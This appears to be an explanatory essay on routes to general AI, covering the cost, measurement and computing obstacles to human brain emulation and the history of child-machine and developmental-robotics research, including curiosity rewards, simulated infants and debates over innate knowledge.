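A human brain has about 2,700 times the volume of a mouse's. At Wellcome's assumed imaging speed, scanning one would take about 55,000 electron microscopes five years. At Schons's price per cubic millimetre, mapping it would cost around $270 billion, although a project of that size would probably find savings. Whatever the budget, using barcodes would also require gene treatment throughout the person's brain before death, because living cells have to make the proteins.

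### Why nobody can record all the neurons

No laboratory has recorded more than 90 percent of any animal's neurons at once, even with methods too slow to show single spikes. The closest attempts covered about 80 percent of a zebrafish larva's brain and half of a worm's neurons. The obstacles differ by animal. A worm bends as it moves, which makes it hard to keep track of which neuron is which. A fly's brain is full of tiny air tubes that scatter light. A zebrafish larva is transparent only for its first week or two. Even then, a microscope that takes in nearly the whole brain produces only one to four images a second.

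Mammals are much harder because their brains are large and opaque. Tissue scatters light, so a microscope can pick out individual cells only to a depth of about 1 to 1.5 millimetres, while a human brain is about 93 millimetres high. Electrodes can go deeper, but each one detects only nearby neurons, and inserting enough to reach every neuron would destroy the brain. In one study, surgeons used high-density probes in eight patients and isolated signals from 596 neurons in total. A single probe picked up at most about 100 neurons at a time, fewer than one in 800 million of a person's neurons, and recordings usually lasted 10 to 20 minutes.

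Researchers can slice and stain dead tissue and take years to image it, so they may eventually map all of a mammal's wiring without ever recording all of its brain activity. Zanichelli and colleagues see no foreseeable way to record all of a mouse's neurons at a useful speed, apart from some very speculative ideas. Anyone emulating a mammal's brain would therefore have to predict what most neurons do from structure. The Allen Institute expects the same for the human brain, even with far more computing power.

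The mapped cubic millimetre of mouse cortex is especially valuable for learning how to make such predictions. Before preserving the brain, researchers recorded the activity of about 75,000 neurons in the animal's visual cortex over nearly 20 hours, so they can compare what neurons did with how they were connected. A rule that predicts activity well in this sample might fail in other parts of the brain or in another species.

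### How large a computer?

For a mouse, Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that simulating one neuron in real time takes 0.3 to 4 million arithmetic operations a second and 15 to 30 kilobytes of memory. Their estimates cover point neurons and neurons with five compartments. Multiplying by the number of neurons in a human brain gives

$$86\times10^{9}\times(0.3\text{ to }4)\times10^{6}\approx(0.03\text{ to }0.3)\times10^{18}\text{ operations a second}$$

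$$86\times10^{9}\times(15\text{ to }30)\text{ kilobytes}\approx1.3\text{ to }2.6\text{ petabytes}.$$

The first result equals 0.03 to 0.3 exaFLOP/s. The European supercomputer JUPITER can perform at least one exaFLOP/s, so on this estimate it already has enough raw speed.

The calculation assumes that a human neuron needs no more computing than a mouse neuron, although most of the computing goes into synapses and nobody knows how many synapses a human brain has. Estimates run from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. The memory comes to between 13 and 26 bytes per synapse at the lower estimate, and between 1.3 and 2.6 bytes at the higher one. Identifying one neuron among 86 billion takes 37 bits, or almost five bytes, so at the higher estimate the program could not even store a plain list of where each synapse leads.

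The speed estimate also assumes that the program skips inactive synapses. Updating each of 100 trillion synapses 10,000 times a second, with one operation per update, would alone take one exaFLOP/s, about three times the upper estimate. Programs can avoid much of this work because most neurons fire only a few times a second, but they would still have to update any synapses that keep changing between spikes.

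Memory and communication are harder to supply than arithmetic. Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra, a recent GPU, has 288 gigabytes of memory, so just holding the model would take about 4,500 to 9,000 of them. They would also have to exchange spikes fast enough to keep up with a living brain. The Digital Brain ran much slower than that, even with only about 600 synapses per neuron, which Schons estimates is a fifth to a tenth of the real number.

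In their 2008 roadmap, Sandberg and Bostrom estimated the computing needed at several levels of detail. A network of spiking neurons would take about $10^{18}$ operations a second, a detailed model of each neuron's electrical behaviour $10^{22}$, and a model that also included the cell's chemistry $10^{25}$. Simulating the random behaviour of single molecules would take $10^{43}$. Most participants in their workshop expected the right level to be one of the first three. The figure calculated from the mouse is 3 to 40 times lower than the roadmap's figure for spiking neurons, and about 30,000 to 400,000 times lower than its figure for detailed electrical models, which divide each neuron into many more parts.

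So the claim that computers are nearly ready holds only if an emulation can use simple model neurons. If it needs the chemistry inside each cell, it would require about ten million machines as fast as JUPITER, based on the roadmap's figure. Sandberg and Bostrom were also too optimistic about prices. They thought a million dollars might buy $10^{18}$ operations a second as early as 2019, but in late 2025 a machine that fast was still a national-scale investment.

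### When do researchers expect it?

Schons writes that a human brain will probably run on a computer "in the next few decades", and that emulations of fruit flies or fish larvae could arrive within years. In May 2026 the Allen Institute also put human emulation a few decades away, and gave three to eight years for the fly and the zebrafish larva. These should not count as separate forecasts, because the institute was presenting the 2025 report, which Schons led and its own researcher Anton Arkhipov helped write. The institute's article gives no calculation behind either date.

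In 2008, Sandberg and Bostrom similarly thought that human emulation should be possible before the middle of the century if detailed electrical models were sufficient. The forecast has slipped little in the eighteen years since, which is better than Markram's record, but it is still too early to check. The forecast for small animals can be judged sooner. Counted from May 2026, it falls between 2029 and 2034. If nobody has emulated a fly or a fish by 2034, the human date will look much too early.

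Money may matter as much as technology. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation, and that a comprehensive programme to emulate a mouse brain would cost from $100 million to billions of dollars. The Allen Institute says a human emulation would need something like an entire data centre and unprecedented funding.

"Digital twins" of the brain are far from emulations, though news about them can suggest otherwise. The Brighter Side of News' *Digital brain twins link aging and dementia with environmental conditions* describes a study that modeled the brains of 6,986 people. Each model has 90 brain regions and is fitted to a scan of the person at rest, so one region stands for nearly a billion neurons on average. For the 2,018 people in whom the researchers compared personal models with group models, the personal models matched the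 scans 12 percent better. The twins could help doctors understand dementia, but they have no memories or skills and weren't designed to have them.

Ruohan Zhang of the University of Warwick and colleagues use "digital twin" more strictly, to mean a model of one living person that researchers keep updating with new measurements. In their review, described in The Brighter Side of News' *Creating a digital copy of the human brain faces a bigger problem*, they argue that measurement limits such a model more than computing does. Since electron microscopy needs dead tissue, they propose combining detailed maps of small samples, statistics about cell types, and scans of the person. That might produce a useful medical model, but a scan cannot show which synapses hold what the person has learned, so a lawyer's digital twin would lack her legal knowledge.

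### Will another kind of AI arrive first?

If human emulation takes until the middle of the century, it will be the first AGI only if every other approach fails for another twenty years or more. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND review that language models drafted and researchers checked, found that prediction markets and models based on computing trends put AGI in the 2030s. In the most recent large expert survey it discusses, which Katja Grace and colleagues carried out in 2023, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, thirteen years earlier than in a 2022 survey.

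If the forecasts for the 2030s are right, emulation comes a distant second. The survey's date makes the order much less clear. None of these forecasting methods has a proven record, and Sarma and colleagues note that changing a question's wording can move the answer by ten to fifteen years. Even without a precise date for AGI, emulation is unlikely to come first, because its supporters do not expect it soon and it depends on several kinds of measurement that do not yet exist for any mammal.

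AI could bring the date forward, as it already has for the fly. An early team needed an average of 11.2 hours of human work to reconstruct each neuron, while the FlyWire team, with better software, needed about 19 minutes. AI might also learn to predict a neuron's behaviour from its structure, which would fill the largest gap in the plan. It would do less to speed up the laboratory work. An experiment on how synapses change during a month of learning takes a month, and a project would probably have to repeat such experiments in several species before anyone trusted the result in a human.

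This can help emulation arrive first only up to a point. Software that traces neurons doesn't need general intelligence, so specialised AI could improve neuroscience greatly while AGI remained out of reach. But if AI can plan and run the whole emulation programme by itself, engineers will already have built a general intelligence by another method. The emulation might then follow quickly, as Goertzel suggested in 2007.

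Research on emulation could also lead to AGI before anyone completes an emulation, because an engineer can use a single idea from it without getting all the essential parts of a brain to work together. Suppose neuroscientists discovered how the cortex changes its synapses to learn a new skill from a few examples. An emulation would need that rule, but an engineer could also try it in an ordinary artificial neural network without scanning anybody's brain. Schons and the Allen Institute both present this use of individual findings as a benefit of the research.

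Researchers borrowed ideas from the brain long before anyone had mapped one. In 1943 Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described how networks of simplified neurons could carry out logical operations. In 1951 Marvin Minsky and Dean Edmonds used vacuum tubes and motorised dials to build a machine with neuron-like units that learned through reinforcement. This was 35 years before biologists published the wiring of even a worm's nervous system. Artificial neural networks have since diverged from biology and are only loosely based on the brain.

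The chance of this happening again depends on how researchers achieve emulation. Sandberg and Bostrom hoped that engineers could copy the brain's parts without understanding how they produce intelligence, but such a copy might offer little to borrow until it was finished. Because nobody can record a whole mammalian brain, the current plan requires general rules that connect structure to behaviour and learning. Those rules are much closer to what an AI engineer could use. They might still be useless outside a brain, for instance if they depend on chemical signals that artificial networks lack. Knowing how a synapse changes also would not by itself explain how billions of synapses produce reasoning.

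## How would a machine develop like a child, and what have such machines learned?

Building a child machine doesn't require a map of a brain, but its designers must decide what the program can do at the start and how experience will change it.

### Turing's child machine

Turing (1950) proposed a machine that develops like a child partly because writing the whole program by hand looked so slow. He guessed that a machine that could pass for a person in written conversation would need no more than about a billion binary digits of storage. He wrote roughly a thousand digits of program a day, so sixty people working at his pace would need fifty years to write that much, provided they discarded none of their work.

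Turing therefore asked how an adult mind gets into its present state. He named three components: the initial state at birth, education, and experience other than education. A programmer would have to write only the initial state. Turing supposed that a child's brain resembles a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets", and he hoped that the mechanism would be easy to program. He assumed that teaching the machine would take about as much work as teaching a human child.

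Turing did not expect the first child machine to be good. The experimenter would teach it, see how well it learned, then alter the program and try again. He compared this process to evolution, with the experimenter's judgement in place of natural selection. He thought it would be faster than evolution, because an experimenter who finds the cause of a weakness can look for a remedy instead of waiting for a helpful mutation to occur by chance.

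Turing had already tried teaching by reward and punishment, an early version of reinforcement learning. He taught one simple machine a few things, but considered his method too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a success. He also saw that this kind of teaching carries very little information, since each signal is only a "yes" or "no". To discover a 1,000-letter poem this way, a pupil would need at least $1{,}000 \times \log_2 26$, or about 4,700, answers if all 26 letters were equally likely. Turing concluded that the teacher needs another channel, such as a language for giving orders.

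Turing saw no need to give the machine legs, because Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind, had shown that education can succeed as long as teacher and pupil can communicate somehow. But he also thought it worth trying to give a machine the best available sense organs and teach it English by pointing at things and naming them.

His proposal has recently come up again in discussions of language models. Developers usually train a model's general abilities first and its values afterwards. In *Formal Raising*, Drechsler and Plump (2026) discuss a proposal called "model raising", which would teach both from the beginning, in a graded order and framed as one individual's experience. The learner would still be the usual network trained on a prepared collection of text.

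### Raising a robot

Developmental robotics builds robots that acquire skills in stages, through exploration and social contact, as infants do. One of its founding statements is *Autonomous Mental Development by Robots and Animals*, a short 2001 article by the computer scientist Juyang Weng and six colleagues, several of them neuroscientists or psychologists. Weng and his colleagues objected that engineers normally do the most important thinking before a machine learns anything. An engineer chooses a task, decides how the machine will represent it and writes a program for it. Learning then only adjusts numbers inside that representation.

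They proposed to build a robot with a body suited to its surroundings, write a general "developmental program" for it and switch it on. People would then raise the robot by interacting with it. The programmer would not know which jobs the robot's future owners might teach it, so the robot would have to form its own representations while it worked. It would also have to build difficult skills on easier ones, as a child learns to hold a pen before learning to write.

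Weng and colleagues' best biological evidence came from ferrets. When researchers routed the nerves from a young ferret's eyes into the pathway for hearing, the auditory cortex gradually organised itself much as visual cortex does, and the animals learned to perform visual tasks with it. The same developmental principles therefore seem to work for sight and sound. Weng's team expected such principles to be simpler than the world itself, and hence easier to program than a long list of separate abilities. The experiment supports the idea of a general learning rule in the cortex, but it gives less support to the idea that such a rule is enough on its own, because each ferret also inherited the rest of its brain.

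Weng's robot, SAIL, had two video cameras, an arm, and buttons marked "good" and "bad". After people pushed it along the corridors of a large building, it could steer itself through similar ones. After they showed it toys and guided its hand to them, it could recognise the toys and reach for them. Weng and his group later reported that SAIL had learned four tasks: navigation, finding objects, turning its eyes towards them, and the early stages of reaching. It learned these without a separate program for each, but they are a very small sample of the tasks a person could learn.

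### Starting with less

A newborn's sight is blurred, and its muscles tend to work in groups instead of one at a time. Many researchers think these limits are useful. In *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it*, Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026) point out that a robot or an animated figure can have 200 to 300 independent movements, and that the number of possible combinations grows exponentially with the number of movements. Blurred vision and linked muscles leave a beginner with fewer possibilities to sort through.

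A simulated infant called MIMo has a version of the blur. López, Lenz and colleagues (2025), in *MIMo grows! Simulating body and sensory development in a multimodal infant model*, pass everything it sees through a filter that depends on its age:

$$C(f) = \begin{cases} 1 - f/a & \text{if } f < a \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $f$ is the fineness of a pattern, measured in stripes per degree of the visual field, and $C$ is the share of its contrast that gets through. The acuity $a$ rises with age. If $a$ is 4, a pattern with one stripe per degree keeps three quarters of its contrast, and a pattern with four or more disappears.

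In *Baby Sophia*, Zarifis, Chalkiadakis and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated infant to touch as many parts of its own body as it could, and it reached more of them when training started with an easier problem. It reached 32 of 34 body parts when every attempt began in the same posture for the first half of training and in random postures for the second half. After equally long training, it reached 26 with only the fixed posture and 24 with only random ones. The paper gives a single result for each schedule, so luck may account for some of the difference.

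### Curiosity

Infants explore without external rewards. They attend most to sequences that are neither very simple nor very complicated, according to research cited by Dupoux and colleagues. Engineers use intrinsic motivation, a reward that the learner generates itself, to get similar behavior from robots.

Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner (2007), in *Intrinsic Motivation Systems for Autonomous Mental Development*, proposed to reward a robot for getting better at prediction. Before each action the robot predicts what it will sense next, and afterwards it measures how wrong it was. Its reward is the recent fall in its average error:

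$$r(t) = \bar{e}(t-\tau) - \bar{e}(t)$$

where $\bar{e}(t)$ is the average error over the latest tries and $\bar{e}(t-\tau)$ is the same average a little earlier.

Suppose a robot can close its hand, watch static on a screen or bat at a hanging toy. It has long since mastered its hand. The static is pure noise, so its guesses about the next image never improve. The toy swings in a way that it can learn. With invented numbers, and averages over 100 tries, its record might look like this:

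| Activity | Average error, tries 1–100 | Average error, tries 101–200 | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closing its hand | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0 |
| Watching static | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Batting the toy | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.15 |

Only the toy earns a reward, so the robot spends more time on it. Over the next hundred tries the error might fall to 0.18, for a reward of 0.07. Once the robot's predictions about the toy stop improving, the reward drops to zero and the robot has a reason to try something else. A robot rewarded for being surprised would watch the static forever, and one rewarded for correct predictions would keep closing its hand.

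The robot has to keep a separate record for each kind of activity. If it compared its errors in the order they occurred, then turning from the static to its own hand would look like a large improvement, from 0.50 to 0.02, although it had learned nothing. Each average must also cover enough tries. If the error on a single try with the static is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, two averages of ten tries will typically differ by about 0.13 by chance alone, nearly as much as the real progress with the toy. With 100 tries in each average, the typical difference falls to about 0.04, but the robot takes longer to notice that it has started to improve.

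An activity that teaches a robot nothing today may teach it something later. For example, a robot can learn little from a toy across the room until it can crawl. The robot therefore needs to choose an activity at random now and then, to check whether it can now make progress on one it had abandoned.

The infant studies fit this scheme, but they do not show that babies calculate anything like $r(t)$, because a built-in preference for moderately predictable things would produce much the same pattern of looking.

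### Learning through a body

Infants start watching their own hands in about the second month. They do it most in the third, and by the fifth they have mostly moved on to reaching for objects. When a baby watches its hand move, it also feels the movement in its joints and has caused the movement itself. This gives it a way to learn which things in view are part of its body.

Zarifis and colleagues used the same coincidence. Their simulated infant first made 10,000 random movements while a program tracked the blobs of colour in its field of view. If the correlation between a blob's motion and the signals from the joints was above 0.6, the program classed the blob as a hand, so it didn't need to be given a hand's colour or shape in advance.

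Acting also helps a learner to tell causes from coincidences, for the same reason that an experimenter learns more by silencing a neuron than by watching it. Some skills can hardly be learned by watching. Babies first roll and crawl, then learn to stand and take a few steps by trial and error rather than by copying adults.

### Learning from other people

Newborns turn towards faces and speech. Older children learn more easily from a demonstration when the adult makes clear that it is meant for them, and they consider whether that adult has been reliable. A learner with these habits gets some of its best information from people who already know what it needs.

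People could teach SAIL by pressing its buttons, but each press conveyed little information, a limitation Turing had complained about. Guiding the robot's hand to a toy gave it much more information at once. Imitation would give it even more, but is difficult. A robot that watches someone open a jar sees the movement from outside, and its own arms are a different length. It must either work out which of its own motor commands correspond to what it saw or find another way to get the lid off. Robotics laboratories often avoid this problem by having a person operate the robot directly while a computer records the commands. Dupoux and colleagues note that this limits how fast a robot can acquire new skills, since someone has to control it through each one.

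### Systems A, B and M

Children switch between these ways of learning without help. A toddler with a new toy may bang it on the floor, watch another child play with it, or listen to an adult's instructions. Dupoux and colleagues, who developed their ideas at Meta, propose an architecture that would switch automatically.

System A learns by observing. It takes part of what the senses deliver, $x_{\text{in}}$, and predicts another part, $x_{\text{tar}}$, which may be hidden or still to come. Engineers call this self-supervised learning, because the data supply the right answers and no person has to label them. Training adjusts the system's weights $\theta$ to minimise the average error

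$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathcal{L}(f_\theta(x_{\text{in}}),\,x_{\text{tar}})\big]$$

where $f_\theta(x_{\text{in}})$ is the prediction and $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far it is from the target. The infant counterpart is the way babies adapt to what surrounds them. Between six and twelve months they become better at distinguishing the sounds of their own language and worse at distinguishing foreign ones.

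System B learns by acting. It is a reinforcement learner, and it looks for behaviour that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^t\, r(s_t,a_t)\right]$$

Here $r$ is the reward for taking action $a_t$ in situation $s_t$, and $\gamma$ is a number below 1 that makes early rewards count for more than late ones.

Each system makes up for a weakness in the other. System B alone needs an enormous number of attempts to learn, so System A gives it simplified descriptions of the world and predictions of what each action would do. A drop in System A's prediction errors can also serve as a curiosity reward for System B. System B, in turn, provides useful data for System A to learn from by turning the head or picking up an object.

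System M does the switching. It monitors a few simple signals, such as the size of prediction errors, whether a face is looking straight at the learner, and whether the body is in pain or low on energy. It then opens or closes connections between the senses, the muscles, a memory store and the other two systems, but never handles the images or motor commands themselves. If an adult looks at the child and starts to demonstrate the toy, System M would direct attention to the adult and start learning in System A. During sleep, it would disconnect the senses and muscles, then replay memories through the other two systems.

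In today's AI, engineers do System M's work by deciding when a language model moves from prediction to reinforcement learning and which data it gets at each stage. Dupoux and colleagues want an outer process modelled on evolution to find System M's rules, which would then be fixed from birth. A learner could get stuck if its rules didn't suit the world it was in, but the researchers argue that even fixed rules could support learning from instruction and from imagined events.

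They call the design a "blueprint" and say it will need substantial further work. Game-playing programs such as MuZero already combine a learned model of the game with a search for good moves, so Systems A and B have worked together in narrow settings. No machine yet has all three parts, and the proposal has no results of its own.

### Cog, a curious robot dog and iCub

Rodney Brooks and his team at MIT worked from 1993 to 2003 on Cog, a humanoid torso with a head, arms and moving eyes. They hoped that a humanlike body and contact with people would lead to humanlike intelligence. In separate experiments, Cog learned to turn its eyes to a target and to point its arm at what it saw. Later it learned to separate objects from their background by poking them. Most of the work over those ten years was engineering, and no single program kept learning throughout the project. Cog's skills did not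 build up into language or toddler-like play.

At Sony's laboratory in Paris, Oudeyer, Kaplan and colleagues gave a robot dog their learning-progress reward. In *The Playground Experiment*, they put the dog on a baby's play mat with one toy it could bite and another it could knock with a paw. Over several hours, it went from disorganised movements to repeating one kind of movement at a time. It then began to aim at the toys, and finally bit the one that could be bitten and struck the one that would swing. Nobody had programmed this sequence. In *Discovering communication* (2006), Oudeyer and Kaplan tested whether curiosity alone could lead a learner to communication by placing a robot among objects, only some of which communicated.

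This is still the clearest demonstration that curiosity can organise a robot's learning. But the researchers gave the dog ready-made movements and sensors that told it when it had bitten something, so it had to learn only what its actions did, not how to perform them. Once it could predict what the toys would do, it also had nothing more to learn from the mat or its small set of movements.

iCub is a child-sized humanoid that European researchers designed in the 2000s for the study of development. They published the design, so many laboratories could work with the same robot. Different groups have taught iCubs to reach, to grasp and to connect words with objects. There is no single length of training to report, because these were mostly separate projects with their own programs. An iCub that learned words in one laboratory did not bring them to a grasping experiment in another. The shared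 body made experiments easier to compare, but it did not give any one robot a long childhood.

### Simulated infants

A simulated infant can't be physically damaged, and the simulation can run faster than real time. *MIMo* (2023) introduced the best-known recent one and demonstrated it reaching, touching its own body and catching. It has two eyes, skin that senses touch, and a body that can move in up to 88 independent ways.

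The 2025 version of MIMo can be set to any age from birth to 24 months. López, Lenz and colleagues scaled its limbs, weight and strength to measurements of real children, and added a delay between its senses and its brain. In a reaching test, MIMo trained for 500,000 rounds with an external reward for touching a target. It succeeded with no delay and with delays of 50 and 200 milliseconds, though it learned more slowly and moved more shakily as the delay grew. The experimenter sets MIMo's age at the start of an experiment, so the test did not follow one learner from birth to 24 months. MIMo still could not hear or interact with a partner.

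*BabyBench* (López, Marcel and colleagues, 2025) is a set of tests built around MIMo that covers more than 30 infant behaviours. The first competition, in 2025, used two of the earliest, touching one's own body and watching one's own hands. Neither came with a reward, so each team had to find a way for the infant to motivate itself.

*Baby Sophia* attempted both. In its self-touch experiment, the simulated infant reached 32 of 34 body parts in 8 million steps, which would be about 22 hours of simulated life at MIMo's default setting of ten milliseconds per step. Zarifis and colleagues credit curiosity alone, but the rewards also reflect a good deal of design. The infant earned 5 points for touching a body part for the first time and 10 for reaching one with a particular hand for the first time. It also earned bonuses for every fifth new part, up to thirty, and another 10 points if both hands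 had explored about equally. The motivation was intrinsic in the sense that the infant computed these rewards from its own sensory input, but its goals came from people who knew which behaviour they wanted.

The infant did less well at watching its hands. After practice with each hand separately and another 1.5 million steps with both, it kept its left hand in view of both eyes more than 98 percent of the time. Its right hand was visible to one eye 4.4 percent of the time and never to the other. The reward was 2 points a step when both eyes saw both hands, and half a point when both saw only one. The infant was therefore earning about a quarter of the available points, and the random variation in its movements was too small for it to find a way to earn more.

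Researchers have most recently tried to give such infants more realistic experience. *Simulating Infant First-Person Sensorimotor Experience via Motion Retargeting from Babies to Humanoids* (2026) transfers movements recorded from babies to humanoid bodies, to reproduce what the babies sensed. *Infant simulator with an embodied caregiver* (Vaculinova and Hoffmann, October 2026) adds an adult to MIMo's world. The adult replays recorded episodes of holding and soothing, and the program produces data about social contact by logging what the infant sees and whether each touch came from itself, the adult or the surroundings. Because the adult only replays recordings, it cannot yet detect what the infant has failed to understand and show it again.

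### Why did progress stop?

The simplest explanation is that these machines had too little computing and too little experience. SAIL and Cog ran on the computers of their day, and the robot dog had a few hours on a mat. Even *Baby Sophia*'s experience came to only 22 hours. A two-year-old who has been awake for eleven hours a day has had about 8,000, more than 350 times as much. The child's experience also included voices, other children and a constant supply of new objects. On this view, the field has never tested its own idea, because nobody has given a developing machine anything like a toddler's experience.

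The other explanation is that the learning programs lack some principle that children's brains have. *Baby Sophia* would probably not have discovered its right hand with more hours of the same training, because its behaviour had already settled. Zarifis and colleagues suggest rewarding the use of both hands and encouraging more exploration. That may well work, but it relies on a person to notice and fix the problem. Dupoux and colleagues argue that a learner should be able to do this itself, by sensing how well it is doing, choosing its own training data and switching between ways of learning. They list this as one of three abilities that current AI lacks.

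A reward for learning progress would supply part of this. Under the rule of Oudeyer and colleagues, the reward for seeing the left hand would have faded once the infant could predict it, whereas *Baby Sophia*'s reward stayed the same however often the infant had seen a hand. Yet the robot dog, which had a progress reward, also stopped when it ran out of things to learn. Curiosity can help a learner choose among activities it can represent, but it doesn't explain how the learner comes to represent something new, such as a number or another person's intention. Weng and colleagues had asked for that ability in a developmental program in 2001.

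Their expectation that general principles would be easier to find than task-specific ones has not held up well. At the field's main conference, IEEE ICDL (2025), Giulio Sandini, one of the researchers behind iCub, still described the search for "a general adaptation process". The competition that year concerned behaviour from the first few months of life. Computers had become enormously faster in the meantime, so a shortage of computing is unlikely to be the whole explanation. But faster computers help only if researchers use them on the problem, and no group has spent as much on a simulated infant as companies spend on a language model.

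An experiment could separate the two explanations. Researchers would keep the learning program unchanged and give it ten times, then a hundred times, as much experience in a world that still had plenty to discover. They would count the skills it learned that nobody had written into the rewards, and measure how much practice each new one took. If skills kept appearing, and later ones came faster because they built on earlier ones, the old machines had too little experience. If the count levelled off, and changing the learning rule raised it again with the same amount of experience, the original program lacked something it needed.

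The richness of the world affects the result, since even a perfect learner would eventually stop improving on the robot dog's mat. Dupoux and colleagues suggest measures that would be harder to satisfy with a carefully chosen reward, such as the number of attempts a machine needs to learn an unfamiliar video game, or the hours of speech it needs to learn a language as well as a child does. None of the machines described here has come close to taking the language test.

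Dupoux and colleagues think that broad, fully autonomous learning is probably decades away. They expect that finding good starting rules would require millions of simulated lives, each long enough to learn in, so their plan also needs a new architecture and far more computing. If the main thing missing is experience, the wait could be much shorter, because a laboratory could start the longer runs with programs it already has.

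## How much must be built in before learning begins?

A newborn starts with a brain shaped by hundreds of millions of years of evolution. SAIL, Cog and the robot dog started with a body, some learning programs and whatever else their engineers built in. The main objection to child machines is that a child's mental development depends heavily on what it inherits, so a simple learner would not develop a mind even with an excellent upbringing.

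### Baby machines that stopped growing

In *Part VI. Common Sense*, a draft chapter of his book *The Emotion Machine*, Minsky (2005) wrote that several projects had tried to build what he called a "baby-machine", and that each had made progress at first and then stopped. He suspected that the programs usually failed because they never found good new ways to represent what they knew. For example, a robot might remember each route through a building as a list of turns, which is useless if someone blocks a corridor on the route. A robot with a map could find another way round, but the first robot would not get a map just by learning more lists.

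Minsky also saw why a learner might reject a better representation even after finding one. A new method usually works less well than a familiar one until the learner has practised it, so a machine that always keeps whatever works best now will discard the new one.

Minsky ruled out only baby machines that start "from scratch". He wrote that anyone who disagreed should try teaching a kitten to read, do calculus or dress itself. The example shows that a human upbringing isn't enough to produce a human mind, but it doesn't show what the kitten lacks, which could be inherited knowledge, a better learning rule or just a larger brain. Minsky could also misjudge what learning can achieve. He expected that large neural networks would never become very clever because they represent knowledge as numbers, but language models represent knowledge that way and can write working software.

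John McCarthy, who named artificial intelligence, argued in *The Well-Designed Child* (1997) that the world has a stable structure and that evolution has fitted brains to it. Objects continue to exist when nobody is looking at them, and they usually move along continuous paths. He thought children were very likely "designed" to interpret what they sense in terms of lasting objects. *McCarthy* (Sparks, 2001), a student's reply, quotes his explanation that earlier artificial babies failed because their builders had assumed a baby that takes nothing for granted except its own sensations.

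McCarthy also thought curiosity needed direction. He pointed out that the saw marks on his office wall contained as much information, in the mathematical sense, as the answer to what was for lunch. Rewarding a robot for learning progress would not supply this direction, because the robot could earn the reward by getting steadily better at predicting the saw marks. Something else would have to make it more interested in lunch than in the saw marks.

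### Every learner starts with a bias

Few people have ever believed in a completely blank slate. Even the behaviourist B. F. Skinner, who explained behaviour mainly by reward, assumed that babies suckle and babble without being taught, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Innateness and Contemporary Theories of Cognition*.

A learner with no built-in preferences could not learn anything general in any case. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador illustrates this with a puzzle: what comes after 2, 4, 6, 8? A program that can only fit straight lines will answer 10. A program that can fit more complicated curves might choose

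$$2n + \tfrac{4}{3}(n-1)(n-2)(n-3)(n-4),$$

which also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 for the first four values of $n$, but then gives 42. The data fit both answers equally well. The program needs an inductive bias, something built in that makes it favour some conclusions over others before it sees data. The dispute about child machines is therefore over how much bias they need and what kind.

### What do infants expect?

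Elizabeth Spelke and other psychologists propose that infants start with, or very early acquire, specialised systems for objects, agents, number and space, known as core knowledge. Carey (2011), in *Precis of the origin of concepts*, defends the related claim that some innate representations are already concepts, not just sensations or links between sensing and moving. She treats them as the starting material for later learning, so a theory still has to explain how a child gets from them to adult concepts.

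Babies can't describe what they expect, so researchers measure how long babies look at different events. A baby shown the same event repeatedly gets bored and looks away. The experimenter then shows two new events and times how long the baby watches each. If babies consistently watch one longer, they can tell the two apart, and they may have found that one surprising.

In his slides for a talk called *The Well-Designed Child*, which is also the title of his paper, McCarthy (2007) describes one of these experiments, which Spelke repeated in 1993 with two-month-old babies. An object moved behind a screen, and a second object came out the other side just when it would have if the first had hit it. Once the babies were bored, the experimenters removed the screen. In one version, the first object hit the second and set it moving. In the other, the first object stopped short and the second moved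 off anyway. The babies looked longer at the version without contact. Control babies, who had not seen the first part, looked equally long at both, so the version without contact wasn't simply more interesting to watch.

McCarthy concluded that babies have innate expectations about how objects move. He challenged engineers to build a robot that "honestly" passes the same test given to babies. The robot could start out knowing about collisions and hidden objects, but it would have to combine the two kinds of knowledge itself.

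In a 1987 experiment, Renée Baillargeon tested whether babies of about four months think a hidden object is still there. The babies watched a screen swing back and forth through a half-circle, like a drawbridge, until they lost interest. She then put a box behind it. In the possible event, the screen swung up, hid the box and stopped where it would have touched the box. In the impossible event, the screen swung all the way over, through the space where the box should have been. The babies looked longer at the impossible event, even though they had already lost interest in the full swing. Babies who saw the same movements with no box in the way did not look longer at the full swing.

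Some researchers think this result has a simpler explanation. Susan Rivera, Ann Wakeley and Jonas Langer reported in 1999 that babies about five months old who skipped the boredom phase looked longer at the full swing whether or not there was a box. They concluded that babies prefer to watch more movement. Other critics suggested that babies who are not yet fully bored prefer what is familiar, and the full swing was the familiar event. Baillargeon's control babies count against both explanations, because they saw the same movements and did not prefer the full swing. But the disagreement shows how much can depend on the boredom phase. We also cannot tell from a few extra seconds of looking whether a baby is reasoning about a hidden box or reacting to something simpler.

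Even if babies do have these expectations, they may have learned them. A two-month-old who has been awake for eight hours a day has had almost 500 hours to watch things move. Dupoux and colleagues cite the work of Spelke and Baillargeon as evidence that babies learn by observation, while McCarthy took the same work as evidence of innate knowledge. Scientific American's *origins of mind 101* lists predictions of the innate view, including that other animals and people in every culture should have the same building blocks. The prediction about cultures is a weak test for knowledge of objects, since babies everywhere could learn it by seeing solid things fall and collide.

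Experiments that control what an animal sees are more informative. Researchers have raised monkeys that never saw a face, and the monkeys still preferred faces when first shown them. This is good evidence for an inherited bias towards faces, though it does not show whether knowledge of objects is inherited too.

### PLATO and the value of objects

In *Intuitive physics learning in a deep-learning model inspired by developmental psychology* (2022), Luis Piloto and colleagues at DeepMind investigated the same question by building PLATO, a program that learned to predict what would happen next in simple computer-made videos of moving objects. They built in object-based perception by giving PLATO outlines that showed which parts of each frame belonged to which object, and PLATO tracked each object over time. It had to learn from the videos how objects behave.

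Piloto and colleagues then tested PLATO much as psychologists test babies. They showed the model pairs of matched events, one possible and one impossible, and measured surprise by the size of its prediction errors. The events tested five expectations, including that objects are solid and that they do not vanish when hidden. After training on as little as 28 hours of video, PLATO made larger errors on the impossible events. A version that learned from whole images, without dividing them into objects, did much worse.

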